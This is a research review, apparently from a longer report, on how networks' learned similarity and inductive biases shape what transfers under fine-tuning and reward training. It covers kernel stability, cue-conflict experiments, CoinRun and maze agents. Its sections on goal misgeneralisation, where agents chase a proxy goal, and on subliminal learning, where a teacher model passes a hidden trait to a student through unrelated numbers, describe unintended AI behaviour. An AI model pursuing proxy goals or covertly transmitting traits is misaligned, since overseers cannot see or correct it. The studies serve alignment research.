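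Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured alignment in two newer models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while training them to classify the sentiment of financial text. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The kernel's size changed during training, but its alignment with the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. A change in size alone is harmless because it acts like a change in learning rate. They also proved that replacing a well-aligned kernel with the initial one introduces only a limited error. At an alignment of 0.99, their bound is about 14% of the largest effect the initial kernel could have. This guarantee is looser than a score of 0.99 suggests, though the error averaged over many inputs may well be smaller.

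Rahimi Afzal and colleagues deliberately make fine-tuning lazy by adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², for moving the weights away from their pretrained values. Without the penalty, their bound on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to training time t. The penalty replaces the factor t with (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ. For λ = 0.5 and t = 10, this is about 2 instead of 10. They also bound how far the fine-tuned model's outputs can be from those of its linearised version. That bound still grows with training time, and it requires a squared-error loss, a sufficiently smooth network and a penalty strong enough to keep the weights in the region where the smoothness holds. Reward training doesn't use a squared-error loss on the model's outputs, and when developers restrain it, they usually penalise changes in output probabilities instead of weights. The theorem gives conditions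 under which a developer could keep similarity nearly constant, but it isn't evidence that similarity stays constant by default.

Zhang and colleagues' argument about forgetting requires only that the relative influence between examples stay similar from pretraining onwards. They call this a reasonable hypothesis because post-training takes few steps compared with pretraining, and because Ren and Sutherland found that relative influence was roughly stable during fine-tuning.

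*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found much less stability in π₀, a pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. While fine-tuning the model to imitate demonstrations, the researchers tested every 5,000 training steps how often its internal activations matched the right instruction, as represented by a separate text encoder. Accuracy was 62.74% before fine-tuning. It dropped sharply early on, partly recovered, then declined again, and never returned to its original level.

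Success on the trained tasks rose almost throughout, so an ordinary test would have shown no problem. Success on altered versions of the tasks rose and then fell, much like the match between the model's activations and the instructions. Across six checkpoints, the rank correlation between that match and success on the altered tasks was 0.943, meaning the two rankings differed by one swap of neighbours. Six checkpoints from one training run are a very small sample, and they aren't independent of each other. Xu and colleagues also added a training objective that kept the activations matched to the instructions, and performance on unfamiliar tasks improved by up to 21.5% on a real robot. Performance on familiar tasks also improved, by up to 18.7%, so better preservation of pretrained similarity may not be the only reason for the gains. The training was imitation throughout, not reward-based,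 and the measure compares activations with instructions rather than gradients with each other.

### Measurements under reward training

There is little direct evidence about how the kernel changes during reward training. The clearest measurement comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who computed the empirical kernel for 256 samples in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training. They measured the relative change in each entry, which avoids the weakness of a single alignment score. The changes clustered tightly around zero after reward training but were spread widely after SFT. This supports the view that the kernel stays nearly constant under reward training, though only for one model and without repeated runs. The results are reported as a histogram without a summary statistic, so it is hard to tell how large the exceptions were.

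Nguyen and colleagues also tested laziness in publicly released models. They compared each finished model's output with that of its linearised version at the same weights, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.125 for four reward-trained models, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by SFT. The gap is large, but the models also differ in their starting points and training data, so it can't be attributed to the training method alone.

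Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, made a better-matched comparison by training four language models on the same mathematics and programming tasks, using SFT and GRPO separately. For seven concepts, including refusal and sycophancy, they collected contrasting examples and measured the distance between the two sides' average activations. GRPO left most of these distances nearly unchanged, while SFT shrank several of them. Across 15 aspects of behaviour that the training did not target, the average shift was 1.53 percentage points after GRPO and 4.96 after SFT. A penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities may explain part of this difference, because adding one to SFT reduced its drift, but SFT still altered the models more than GRPO did. The measurements cover only a small part of what a network represents, and distances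 between activations do not capture the full kernel.

A network's weights can move steadily in one direction while its gradients change, so straight-line movement during training doesn't show that the model's similarity stays fixed. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked weights and the log probabilities of fixed texts during reward training. In 13 settings, both moved in nearly straight lines over time. A straight line typically explained more than 70% of a weight's variation, against about 40% in SFT. The pattern held at a tenfold higher learning rate and for weights that had changed by more than 5%, so small updates are not the main reason for it. The paper's mathematical explanation assumes that the kernel is nearly constant but does not measure it.

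One experiment suggests that modest changes during reward training can alter the effect of later rewards. Tomihari found that the classifier, the model's final layer, changed sooner than the other parts of Pythia-2.8B. The kernel's gradient component contains the classifier, so changing the classifier changes the kernel. When Tomihari trained only the classifier first and then all the layers, the reward rose faster in the first epoch of full training than in a standard run, although the overall size of the classifier's weights had hardly changed. Tomihari did not measure the kernel's drift, but the faster rise is what we would expect if the first stage had made the kernel more useful for the task.

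### Do small weight changes imply stable similarity?

Reward training can leave most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after training. In four models trained on their own scored outputs, between 68.5% and 86.0% of weights were unchanged. The share was similar or higher in models trained by preference optimisation, reaching 96.0%, but only 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The main reason seems to be that the reward-training texts were close to what the model would already write. SFT also changed few weights when it used a model's own selected outputs.

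Rounding may account for some of the sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and the models store weights in a format with about three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00006 apart, so saving the model can erase a smaller change. Still, the weights that changed were evidently the important ones. When the researchers repeated a reward-training run and let only those weights change, the model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8% after the full run.

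A model's similarity can change a lot even when few of its weights do. In the small network above, only two of the 200 parameters changed, yet the similarity between the two lists went from 0.98 to −0.34. The changes in language models are also broader than their sparsity suggests. Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread over nearly all layers, and the matrices of changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so the changes were not confined to a few directions.

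Released models show the same mismatch, so counting unchanged weights is a poor substitute for measuring the kernel. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, 69.5% of one SFT model's weights were unchanged, compared with 53.8% and 45.5% for two of the reward-trained models. Yet the linear approximation failed badly for the SFT model and worked well for those two.

### When training continues on hard problems

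Most of the evidence for stability under reward training comes from models that could already solve many of their training problems. Nguyen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on mathematics problems that were hard for it, and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps. The linear approximation began to break down during this run. Over the same period, the model solved more of the problems on which the original had scored zero, but became less accurate on easier ones. A problem on which the original had scored zero counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was right.

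The timing fits the theory of lazy training, since a network gains most from changing its features when its initial kernel handles the task badly. It doesn't prove that the changed features caused the new solutions, and the experiment covers only one small model and one subject. If the pattern holds more widely, a kernel measured before training will be a good guide to short runs on problems the model can already often solve, but a poorer guide to long runs on problems it almost never solves.

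## How do researchers find out what a network treats as similar?

Kernels take a lot of computation for large models, and researchers who study inductive bias mostly look at behaviour instead. They train a network on examples that fit two rules equally well, then test it on inputs where the rules disagree. They can then change one part of the learner, such as its architecture or pretraining, and repeat the experiment to see whether the outcome changes.

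### Two cues that always agree

In this invented example, a network learns to label short messages. Capital letters and questions always occur together in its training set but appear separately in its test set.

| Set | In capitals | Question | Label | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | yes | yes | 1 | 50 |
| Training | no | no | 0 | 50 |
| Test | yes | no | – | 20 |
| Test | no | yes | – | 20 |

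Suppose the trained network gives label 1 to 18 of the 20 capitalised statements and to 3 of the 20 lower-case questions. Its answers fit the capitals rule on 18 + 17 = 35 of the 40 test messages. The training labels supported both rules equally, so the imbalance must come from the learner.

The network might also be unable to recognise questions. To check this, researchers train two fresh copies on 100 messages, with 25 for each combination of the cues. One copy is trained to label messages by capitals and the other by whether they are questions. If both copies label new messages correctly, the network can learn either cue, and the original result reflects a preference. If the copy trained on questions stays near 50% accuracy, the original result shows only that the network could not learn to recognise questions.

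The kernel explains how a network can pass both controls and still strongly favour one cue. Suppose the network has two fixed features, each with a trainable weight. The first is 3 for capitals and −3 for lower case, and the second is 1 for questions and −1 for statements. A capitalised question has features (3, 1), so its kernel with itself is 10. Its kernel is 8 with a capitalised statement, (3, −1), and −8 with a lower-case question, (−3, 1). An update on the capitalised question therefore changes the output for the capitalised statement by 80% as much, and the output for the lower-case question by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the control for questions, the updates to the capitals weight cancel out and the question weight grows. That copy of the network also succeeds, but at first it needs nine times as many steps as the copy in the control for capitals to change its output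 by the same amount.

Researchers can use this design to answer Goodman's question about respects only for the cues they thought to separate. For example, a network that passes the question control may have learned to detect question marks, and researchers would need a test without question marks to find out.

### Changing the architecture

The best-known application concerns photographs, in which an object's shape and surface texture nearly always point to the same label. Geirhos and colleagues separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) with "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. Researchers summarise such results as a shape bias, the percentage of answers that match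 the shape out of all those that match either the shape or the texture.

Vision transformers, which can relate distant patches of an image to each other, seemed to behave more like people. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports a higher shape bias for a transformer than for traditional convolutional networks. In *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021), shape bias was 26.17% for the convolutional ResNet-50, 29.37% for a very small transformer and 55.35% for a large one. The gap between the two transformers was far larger than the gap between the small one and ResNet-50, so architecture family explains only part of these results.

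The models compared also differed in more than architecture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) compares models only within each family, because its transformers were trained with extra image mixing and its convolutional networks were not. The training signal also matters. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that convolutional networks had a lower shape bias than transformers, but the gap was marginal when both had learned from image captions through a method called CLIP.

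The test images are another source of doubt. When *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) replaced the textured backgrounds of the cue-conflict images with white, the vision transformers' shape bias rose to between 70% and 80%. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also showed a fairly strong shape bias. Either the architecture alone favours shape on these images, or the test partly measures something simpler than shape bias.

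Shape bias also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A network that gives 45 shape answers, 45 texture answers and 10 others scores 50%, and so does one that gives 5, 5 and 90. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* avoids this by scoring sensitivity to each cue separately. The transformers Swin-B and CMT-S had similar scores for shape (0.80 and 0.83), but their scores for texture differed considerably (0.75 and 0.61).

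Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, each with a coloured band beside it. Both the digit and the colour predicted the correct output. The researchers kept the training data the same but changed the activation function, which transforms each unit's input, and multiplied that input by a constant. With small constants, the networks relied on the colour. With intermediate ones, they learned the digit better, and with larger ones they became worse at it again. The architecture had therefore changed which cue the networks used.

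Researchers still find such effects largely by trial and error. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that they lack descriptors for comparing architectures precisely without training and testing them.

### Changing the pretraining

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, applied the ambiguous design to RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained 12 models, three on each of four amounts of text ranging from 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

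The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while negative sentences had neither property. Each test sentence had only one of these properties and followed a different template from the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by recognising a familiar pattern. They scored each result from −1, for consistent use of the surface feature, to 1, for consistent use of the linguistic one.

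In the controls, most models learned every feature almost perfectly, but those with less than 100 million words of pretraining handled two grammatical features poorly, and the researchers excluded the affected results. Yet in the ambiguous tasks, all 12 of the researchers' own models mainly followed the surface features. Only the public RoBERTa followed the linguistic features with some regularity, and it still used the surface features much of the time. Models evidently needed much less text to be able to represent a feature than to come to rely on it.

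The researchers also measured how strongly each model preferred the surface rule by replacing some training sentences with ones that contradicted it. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule when 0.1% to 0.3% of the training sentences contradicted the surface rule. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed 0.3% to 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. The preference also depended on the surface cue. Most models ignored sentence length even without contradicting examples, but strongly followed title-style capital letters.

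Warstadt and colleagues chose the model size separately for each amount of pretraining text, and the public RoBERTa had also learned from additional sources such as news, so the models differed in more than the amount of text. The trend across the smaller models supports an effect of the amount of text, but the evidence for the step to consistent linguistic generalisation comes from a single model that differed in several ways. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) concludes more broadly that pretraining can give a network entirely different inductive biases from those of a network trained from scratch.

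In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked whether they could predict which cue a model would use. Their predictor was extractability, or how easily the model learns to detect a cue. They measured it by description length, the number of bits needed to send someone a list of labels in batches. After each batch, the receiver trains a copy of the model on the labels so far and uses it to guess the next ones, so the sender transmits only what the model gets wrong. The faster the model learns the cue, the fewer bits the list takes.

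In a test with artificial sequences of ten numbers, the misleading cue was always the presence of a 2, which took about 400 bits. When the reliable cue was the presence of a 1, which took about 300 bits, a small network learned to rely on it when 0.1% of the training examples separated the two cues. When the reliable cue was that the first and last numbers matched, which took almost 400,000 bits, the network kept failing even when many examples separated the cues.

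Lovering and colleagues then tested pretrained language models on 20 grammar tasks. The easier the reliable cue was to extract relative to the misleading one, the fewer examples separating the two cues a model needed before it used the reliable cue. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the number of examples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

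These results support the middle claim, because extractability predicts behaviour that the researchers did not use to measure it. But all of a model's weights could change during the measurement, so the result reflects how fast the model learns a cue as well as what its pretrained representations contain. The measurement also requires examples in which the cues appear separately. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not establish a causal link, which would require changing a cue's extractability and seeing whether the model's use of the cue changes.

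### Removing gradient descent

If architecture provides much of the bias, it should be visible in untrained networks. Teney and colleagues drew random weights for many networks, recorded each network's output across a grid of inputs, and measured how complex the resulting function was. With the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, nearly every random network computed a simple, smoothly varying function. With other activations, such as the hyperbolic tangent, the functions became much more complex when networks were deeper or weights were larger. Network width made no difference.

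The same bias toward simple functions appeared after training. Teney and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a task based on remainders after division, with labels that alternated faster in each version. ReLU networks could fit all three training sets, but answered new inputs correctly only in the version with the slowest alternation. Some networks with other activations learned all three after the researchers tuned the constant in front of the activation. The bias can therefore help or hurt, depending on the task.

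An untrained GPT-2 also tended to produce repetitive sequences that compress well, and replacing its activation function changed how repetitive they were. But the complexity of a network's outputs is only a crude description of its bias. It would not show whether the network treats a sum written in French as more similar to a sum written in English or to a French poem.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks without gradient descent. Their "guess-and-check" method draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network labels every training example correctly, and repeats until one does. They used networks with over 10,000 parameters and two classes of image. The guess-and-check networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained by gradient descent, even though such networks could in principle fit the training images and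 still get all 10,000 test images wrong.

Chiang and colleagues compared gradient descent with random guessing only among networks with similar training loss. They note that gradient descent would otherwise have done much better, because random guessing mostly finds solutions with higher loss. They also used only 2 to 32 training images. If each guess had an independent 50% chance of labelling each image correctly, 32 images would take about 2^32, or 4.3 billion, attempts. For larger sets, they used searches that improve the weights step by step without gradients. Accuracy was again similar, but they acknowledge that these tests do not directly support their explanation that good solutions fill most of the space of weights that fit the data.

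Teney and colleagues found that the guess-and-check result held when they changed the loss function but disappeared when they used an architecture they had built to have no bias towards simplicity. This suggests that random solutions generalise because of the architecture, not the loss.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, guess-and-check generalises worse as the network becomes wider and better as it becomes deeper. By contrast, wider networks did better in Chiang and colleagues' earlier image experiments.

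*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation for why random solutions can work. If a small ReLU network can compute the correct function, a large one can contain it in an enormous number of ways, so a random solution is likely to behave like the small network. For a small network of width w and depth d inside a large one of width W and depth D, the bound on the error is proportional to w·d·W·D/n, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. Doubling W doubles the bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The result shows that gradient descent isn't always necessary for generalisation. But nobody could train a language model by picking solutions at random, and a trained model's behaviour may still depend on the path that gradient descent took.

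### Changing the starting weights

Subliminal learning suggests that two networks with the same architecture can differ in what they treat as similar if they start from different weights. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their design. Researchers prompt a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on these numbers, which contain no reference to the trait. Afterwards, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal or answers with cat puns. The effect is reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

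Cloud and colleagues reported that traits generally passed between models with the same or closely matched starting weights, but not between unrelated models. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the numbers contain a message about cats that any model could learn from.

A short calculation shows why matching weights could matter. It applies to a teacher that acquired its trait through a small change Δ to its weights, and not to one that was only prompted:

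- The student still has the teacher's original weights. Let J be the matrix of gradients of the model's outputs on some sequence of numbers. The teacher's outputs there then differ from the student's by about JΔ.
- One gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with a squared-error loss, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ.
- The inner product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative.

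Whatever the sequence is about, the student moves towards the teacher's weights or at right angles to that direction. This is not guaranteed if the two models start from unrelated weights, because their gradients then differ. The calculation gives no minimum size for the movement, so it does not show that a visible trait will always pass to the student.

The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains only small matrices added to the network. If this is right, similarity depends on which parameters a developer trains, as well as on architecture and pretraining. All of this evidence comes from imitation rather than reward training.

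### What must hold for reward training

Most of the studies above used supervised learning. The kernel works the same way when the training signal is a reward, so a cue that dominates under supervision should have an advantage under reward too. But reward training can connect a behaviour to a cue only if the model sometimes produces that behaviour when the cue is present. In long answers, the half-finished solution may matter more than any cue in the prompt.

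Researchers also need to measure the bias in the model that reward training starts from, which has often been through supervised fine-tuning. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) placed ambiguous examples in the prompts of two GPT-3 models without changing any weights. On two sentence-pair tasks, the base model tended to follow shallow cues such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned one tended to follow meaning. Measuring the base model could therefore mislead researchers about the tuned one. Even a correct measurement may become outdated during a long training run, as Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with hard problems suggests.

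In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested the connection directly by repeating Lovering and colleagues' design with rewards. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, starting from a version already tuned on film reviews because the original was biased towards positive text. The model earned a high reward for positive text if the prompt contained the reliable cue, and for negative text if it didn't. In one task, the reliable cue was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the misleading cue was the word "review" before the rating.

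When no training prompt separated the reliable cue from the misleading one, the models earned more on test prompts that did separate them in tasks where the reliable cue was easier to extract. In three tasks where that cue was progressively harder to extract, 1%, 5% and 50% of training prompts had to separate the cues for the models to earn a high reward when only the misleading cue was present. In the hardest task, the model seems to have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which earned the reward on most of its training inputs.

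The results were less clear for prompts that contained only the reliable cue, a kind of prompt that never occurred in training. On these prompts, more evidence against the misleading cue helped in one task but not consistently in the others. Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither cue, and used small models with one pair of cues at a time. Their experiment is good evidence that extractability matters under reward training, but it doesn't show how much it matters in a large model that writes long answers.

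### Results that would count against each claim

The weak claim, that transfer depends on the learner's bias, would be doubtful if changing the learner never changed the outcome, for example if convolutional networks, transformers and models with different pretraining all followed the same cue after the same ambiguous rewards. This would not strictly refute the claim, since the learners might all share a bias, but bias would no longer explain any difference in transfer. The supervised experiments already show that changing the learner can change the outcome, and agents trained in mazes by reward alone provide a test without pretraining.

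To test the middle claim, researchers would have to choose a measure of similarity, record its predictions before reward training, and then compare predicted with actual transfer across many pairs of cues. A correlation near zero would count against that measure, and repeated failures of different measures would count against the claim itself. A moderate correlation would leave much unexplained. In Lovering and colleagues' study, the squared rank correlation, which gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, is 67% for BERT but only 25% for GPT-2.

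The strong claim needs a more careful test, because a model can change its behaviour while what it treats as similar stays fixed. In the example with messages, adding enough lower-case questions with label 1 and capitalised statements with label 0 would make the network classify messages by whether they are questions, even though its features and kernel would not change. Warstadt and colleagues found that some models switched rules after a few contradicting examples, but for the same reason this is not evidence against a fixed similarity.

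A better test would start with two copies of one pretrained model. Researchers would reward one copy on tasks where the first cue matters and the other on tasks where the second does. They would then give both copies the same ambiguous rewards for a new response that both had been equally likely to give on every test input. If similarity had stayed fixed, both copies should follow the same cue. If each followed the cue from its earlier rewards, reward training would have changed which inputs the model treats as similar, and the strong claim would be false for that model and length of training. Researchers can also test what the claim implies about pretraining by controlling a model's pretraining text before they apply the same reward.

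## What do agents trained by reward alone carry over?

Game-playing agents that learn from scratch are a simpler test case than language models because they have no pretraining. Their networks start from random weights and learn only from scored attempts at the game, so whatever they carry over to new levels must come from the architecture, the training levels, the learning algorithm and the starting weights.

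### How many levels an agent needs

Researchers used to test such agents mostly on the levels they had trained on, which showed little about how the agents would do on new ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game that keeps training and test levels separate. A program generates as many levels as the researchers need. In each level, a character starts on the far left, must get past obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin on the far right.

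"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels of the video game CoinRun and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on the old ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. IMPALA-CNN, a deeper convolutional network, did better on new levels than the three-layer Nature-CNN, whatever the number of training levels. Making the agents' actions more random during training also improved their results on new levels, and it helped more than standard remedies for overfitting such as penalising large weights.

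*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studied one reason agents need so many levels. An agent can learn to rely on parts of the image that correlate with progress in the training levels but don't affect the game. In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the agent relied heavily on the timer and scoreboard, and it could reach its usual training score when shown only the scoreboard. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA-CNN.

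A small linear example shows why more levels help. Suppose the correct action is a number s, which the agent receives through two inputs. One input works the same way in every level, and the other exists only in the current level, like a background texture. The action is a weighted sum of the inputs, so in each training level the two weights must add up to 1. All weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes the shared input's weight in every level, but changes each level's own weight only in that level. After training on n levels, the shared weight is n/(n + 1) and each of the others is 1/(n + 1).

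In a new level, only the shared input has a trained weight, so the agent's action is 50% of the correct size after training on one level, 90% after nine and 99% after 99. Its actions on the training levels are perfect in all three cases. The similarity between the same state in two different levels is 0.5 in each case, because the levels share one of the two inputs. Training on more levels therefore improves transfer here without changing similarity.

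Song and colleagues also compared 16 network designs on the same 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen reached the full reward of 10 in training, but their rewards on new levels ranged from 3.0 for AlexNet to 6.5 for Inception-ResNet. In another test, they gave networks only level-specific inputs, so the networks could succeed only by memorising. Nature-CNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA-CNN could memorise two but not five, and a larger IMPALA network could not memorise even two. Of the three, the larger IMPALA network had the most parameters and did best on new CoinRun levels. Architecture clearly affects how much transfers, but a network's size is a poor predictor of whether it will transfer more or less.

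### When the coin moves

These tests measured only whether agents still succeeded on new levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what agents do when two goals that always coincided in training no longer do. They trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then placed it at random. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent on new inputs but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

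An agent that runs right will often collect a misplaced coin by accident, so the share of coins collected can be misleading. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The original agents could evidently have learned to pursue coins, but their training didn't distinguish that goal from another they could learn, so their inductive bias determined which one they learned.

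The same experience can also produce different biases in two parts of one agent. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases. The actor had therefore learned to move right, not to reach the wall that the critic had learned to value. A single measure of similarity for the whole agent would have missed this difference.

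### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues then removed position as a cue. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line placed at random in a maze, and tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. A digital image stores each pixel as separate amounts of red, green and blue, and the agents had learned to detect the goal through one of these channels rather than to prefer colour in general. On a black background, for example, an agent that relies on the green channel can detect a yellow gem but not a pure red line, while an agent that relies on the red channel can detect both.

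The choice of channel was arbitrary. Agents trained by the same procedure could end up with different preferences if only the random seed (the number that sets the random choices made in training) differed. This counts against any claim that architecture alone determines which inputs an agent treats as similar. Similarity could still be set before the first reward, because the seed normally determines the starting weights. But the seed usually also determines the order of the training levels and the agent's random actions, so changing it changes all three together.

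### Mazes with coloured shapes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most systematic study of what agents trained by reward alone pursue. Its agents saw an 8-by-8 maze as an image and moved one cell at a time. Reaching the goal object earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. The 12 goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

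Brown and Young trained one agent on each of these goals. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which could be any of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one goal and 96 with two, or 108 in all. For part of the analysis, they added 190 agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total of 298.

For the tests, the researchers added green objects and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond, which had never been goals. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached each object first. Training had not rewarded any particular choice between two such objects, so the agents could have chosen erratically.

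Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability σ(score of A − score of B). Under this assumption, an agent's choices must be consistent with one another. If it chooses A over B with odds of three to one and B over C with odds of two to one, it must choose A over C with odds of six to one, or 86% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs. In the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the agent preferred the object with the higher score 89.73% of the time. This shows that the preferences were coherent, but not that anyone could have predicted them from the agents' training, because the scores came from each agent's own choices.

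Shape usually had more influence than colour, but the influence of individual shapes and colours varied widely. Crosses had the most influence overall, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

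Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to pursue crosses, but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, which the second stage never rewarded. But when the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, the agent became more attracted to red and learned to value crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

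Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. An agent that already pursues red objects will earn most of the reward for a red cross without using its shape. In some of Brown and Young's training runs, reward did not drop as usual when the goal changed, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. Brown and Young also relate their results to the loss of plasticity, in which networks gradually get worse at learning new things. That alone would not easily explain why agents learn the second goal's shape so much less well when the goals share a colour.

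### Latent policy gradients, step by step

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its sequence of goals. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how reward would change them:

1. A list φ of ten entries describes each object, one entry for each of four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and zeros elsewhere.
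2. The object's value to the agent is v = φ·Sw. The list w holds the agent's ten numbers, which change in training. The matrix S is the same for all agents, and it determines how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects others.
3. If two objects have values v₁ and v₂, the agent reaches the first with probability e^(v₁)/(e^(v₁) + e^(v₂) + 1). The 1 accounts for episodes in which it reaches neither.
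4. To simulate training, the method adjusts w in 100 small steps that make the agent more likely to reach the goal. An extra term with weight τ keeps this probability from approaching 100%, so a lone goal's value settles near 1/τ.
5. For a second goal, the simulation continues from the w that the first one produced.
6. An outer loop compares the predicted choices with the real ones and adjusts S, τ and a common starting value for w. These are 57 numbers in total, shared by all the agents.

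If a simulated stage without a second object in the maze runs to completion, its effect on any other object φ′ has a simple form:

Δv(φ′) = (1/τ − v(φ)) · k(φ′, φ) / k(φ, φ), where k(φ′, φ) = φ′·SSᵀφ.

The first factor is how much the goal φ can still gain. The fraction is the other object's share of that gain. This small model's kernel, k, stays constant because the value is linear in w. The method therefore tests how much of the agents' behaviour a single fixed similarity can explain.

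The fitted matrix can be used to work through an example of blocking. The table below uses Brown and Young's values for SSᵀ and τ. For simplicity, w starts at zero and each stage runs to completion. An object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values.

| Training goals | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
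| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In every row that ends with a red cross, the values of red and cross add up to 1.43, which is 1/τ. After training on a blue diamond, a red cross has a value of −0.17, so its value has slightly further to rise than at the start, and the cross shape ends up at 0.93. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60, so its value has less far to rise and the cross shape reaches only 0.36. The second stage hardly changes the value of diamonds in either case.

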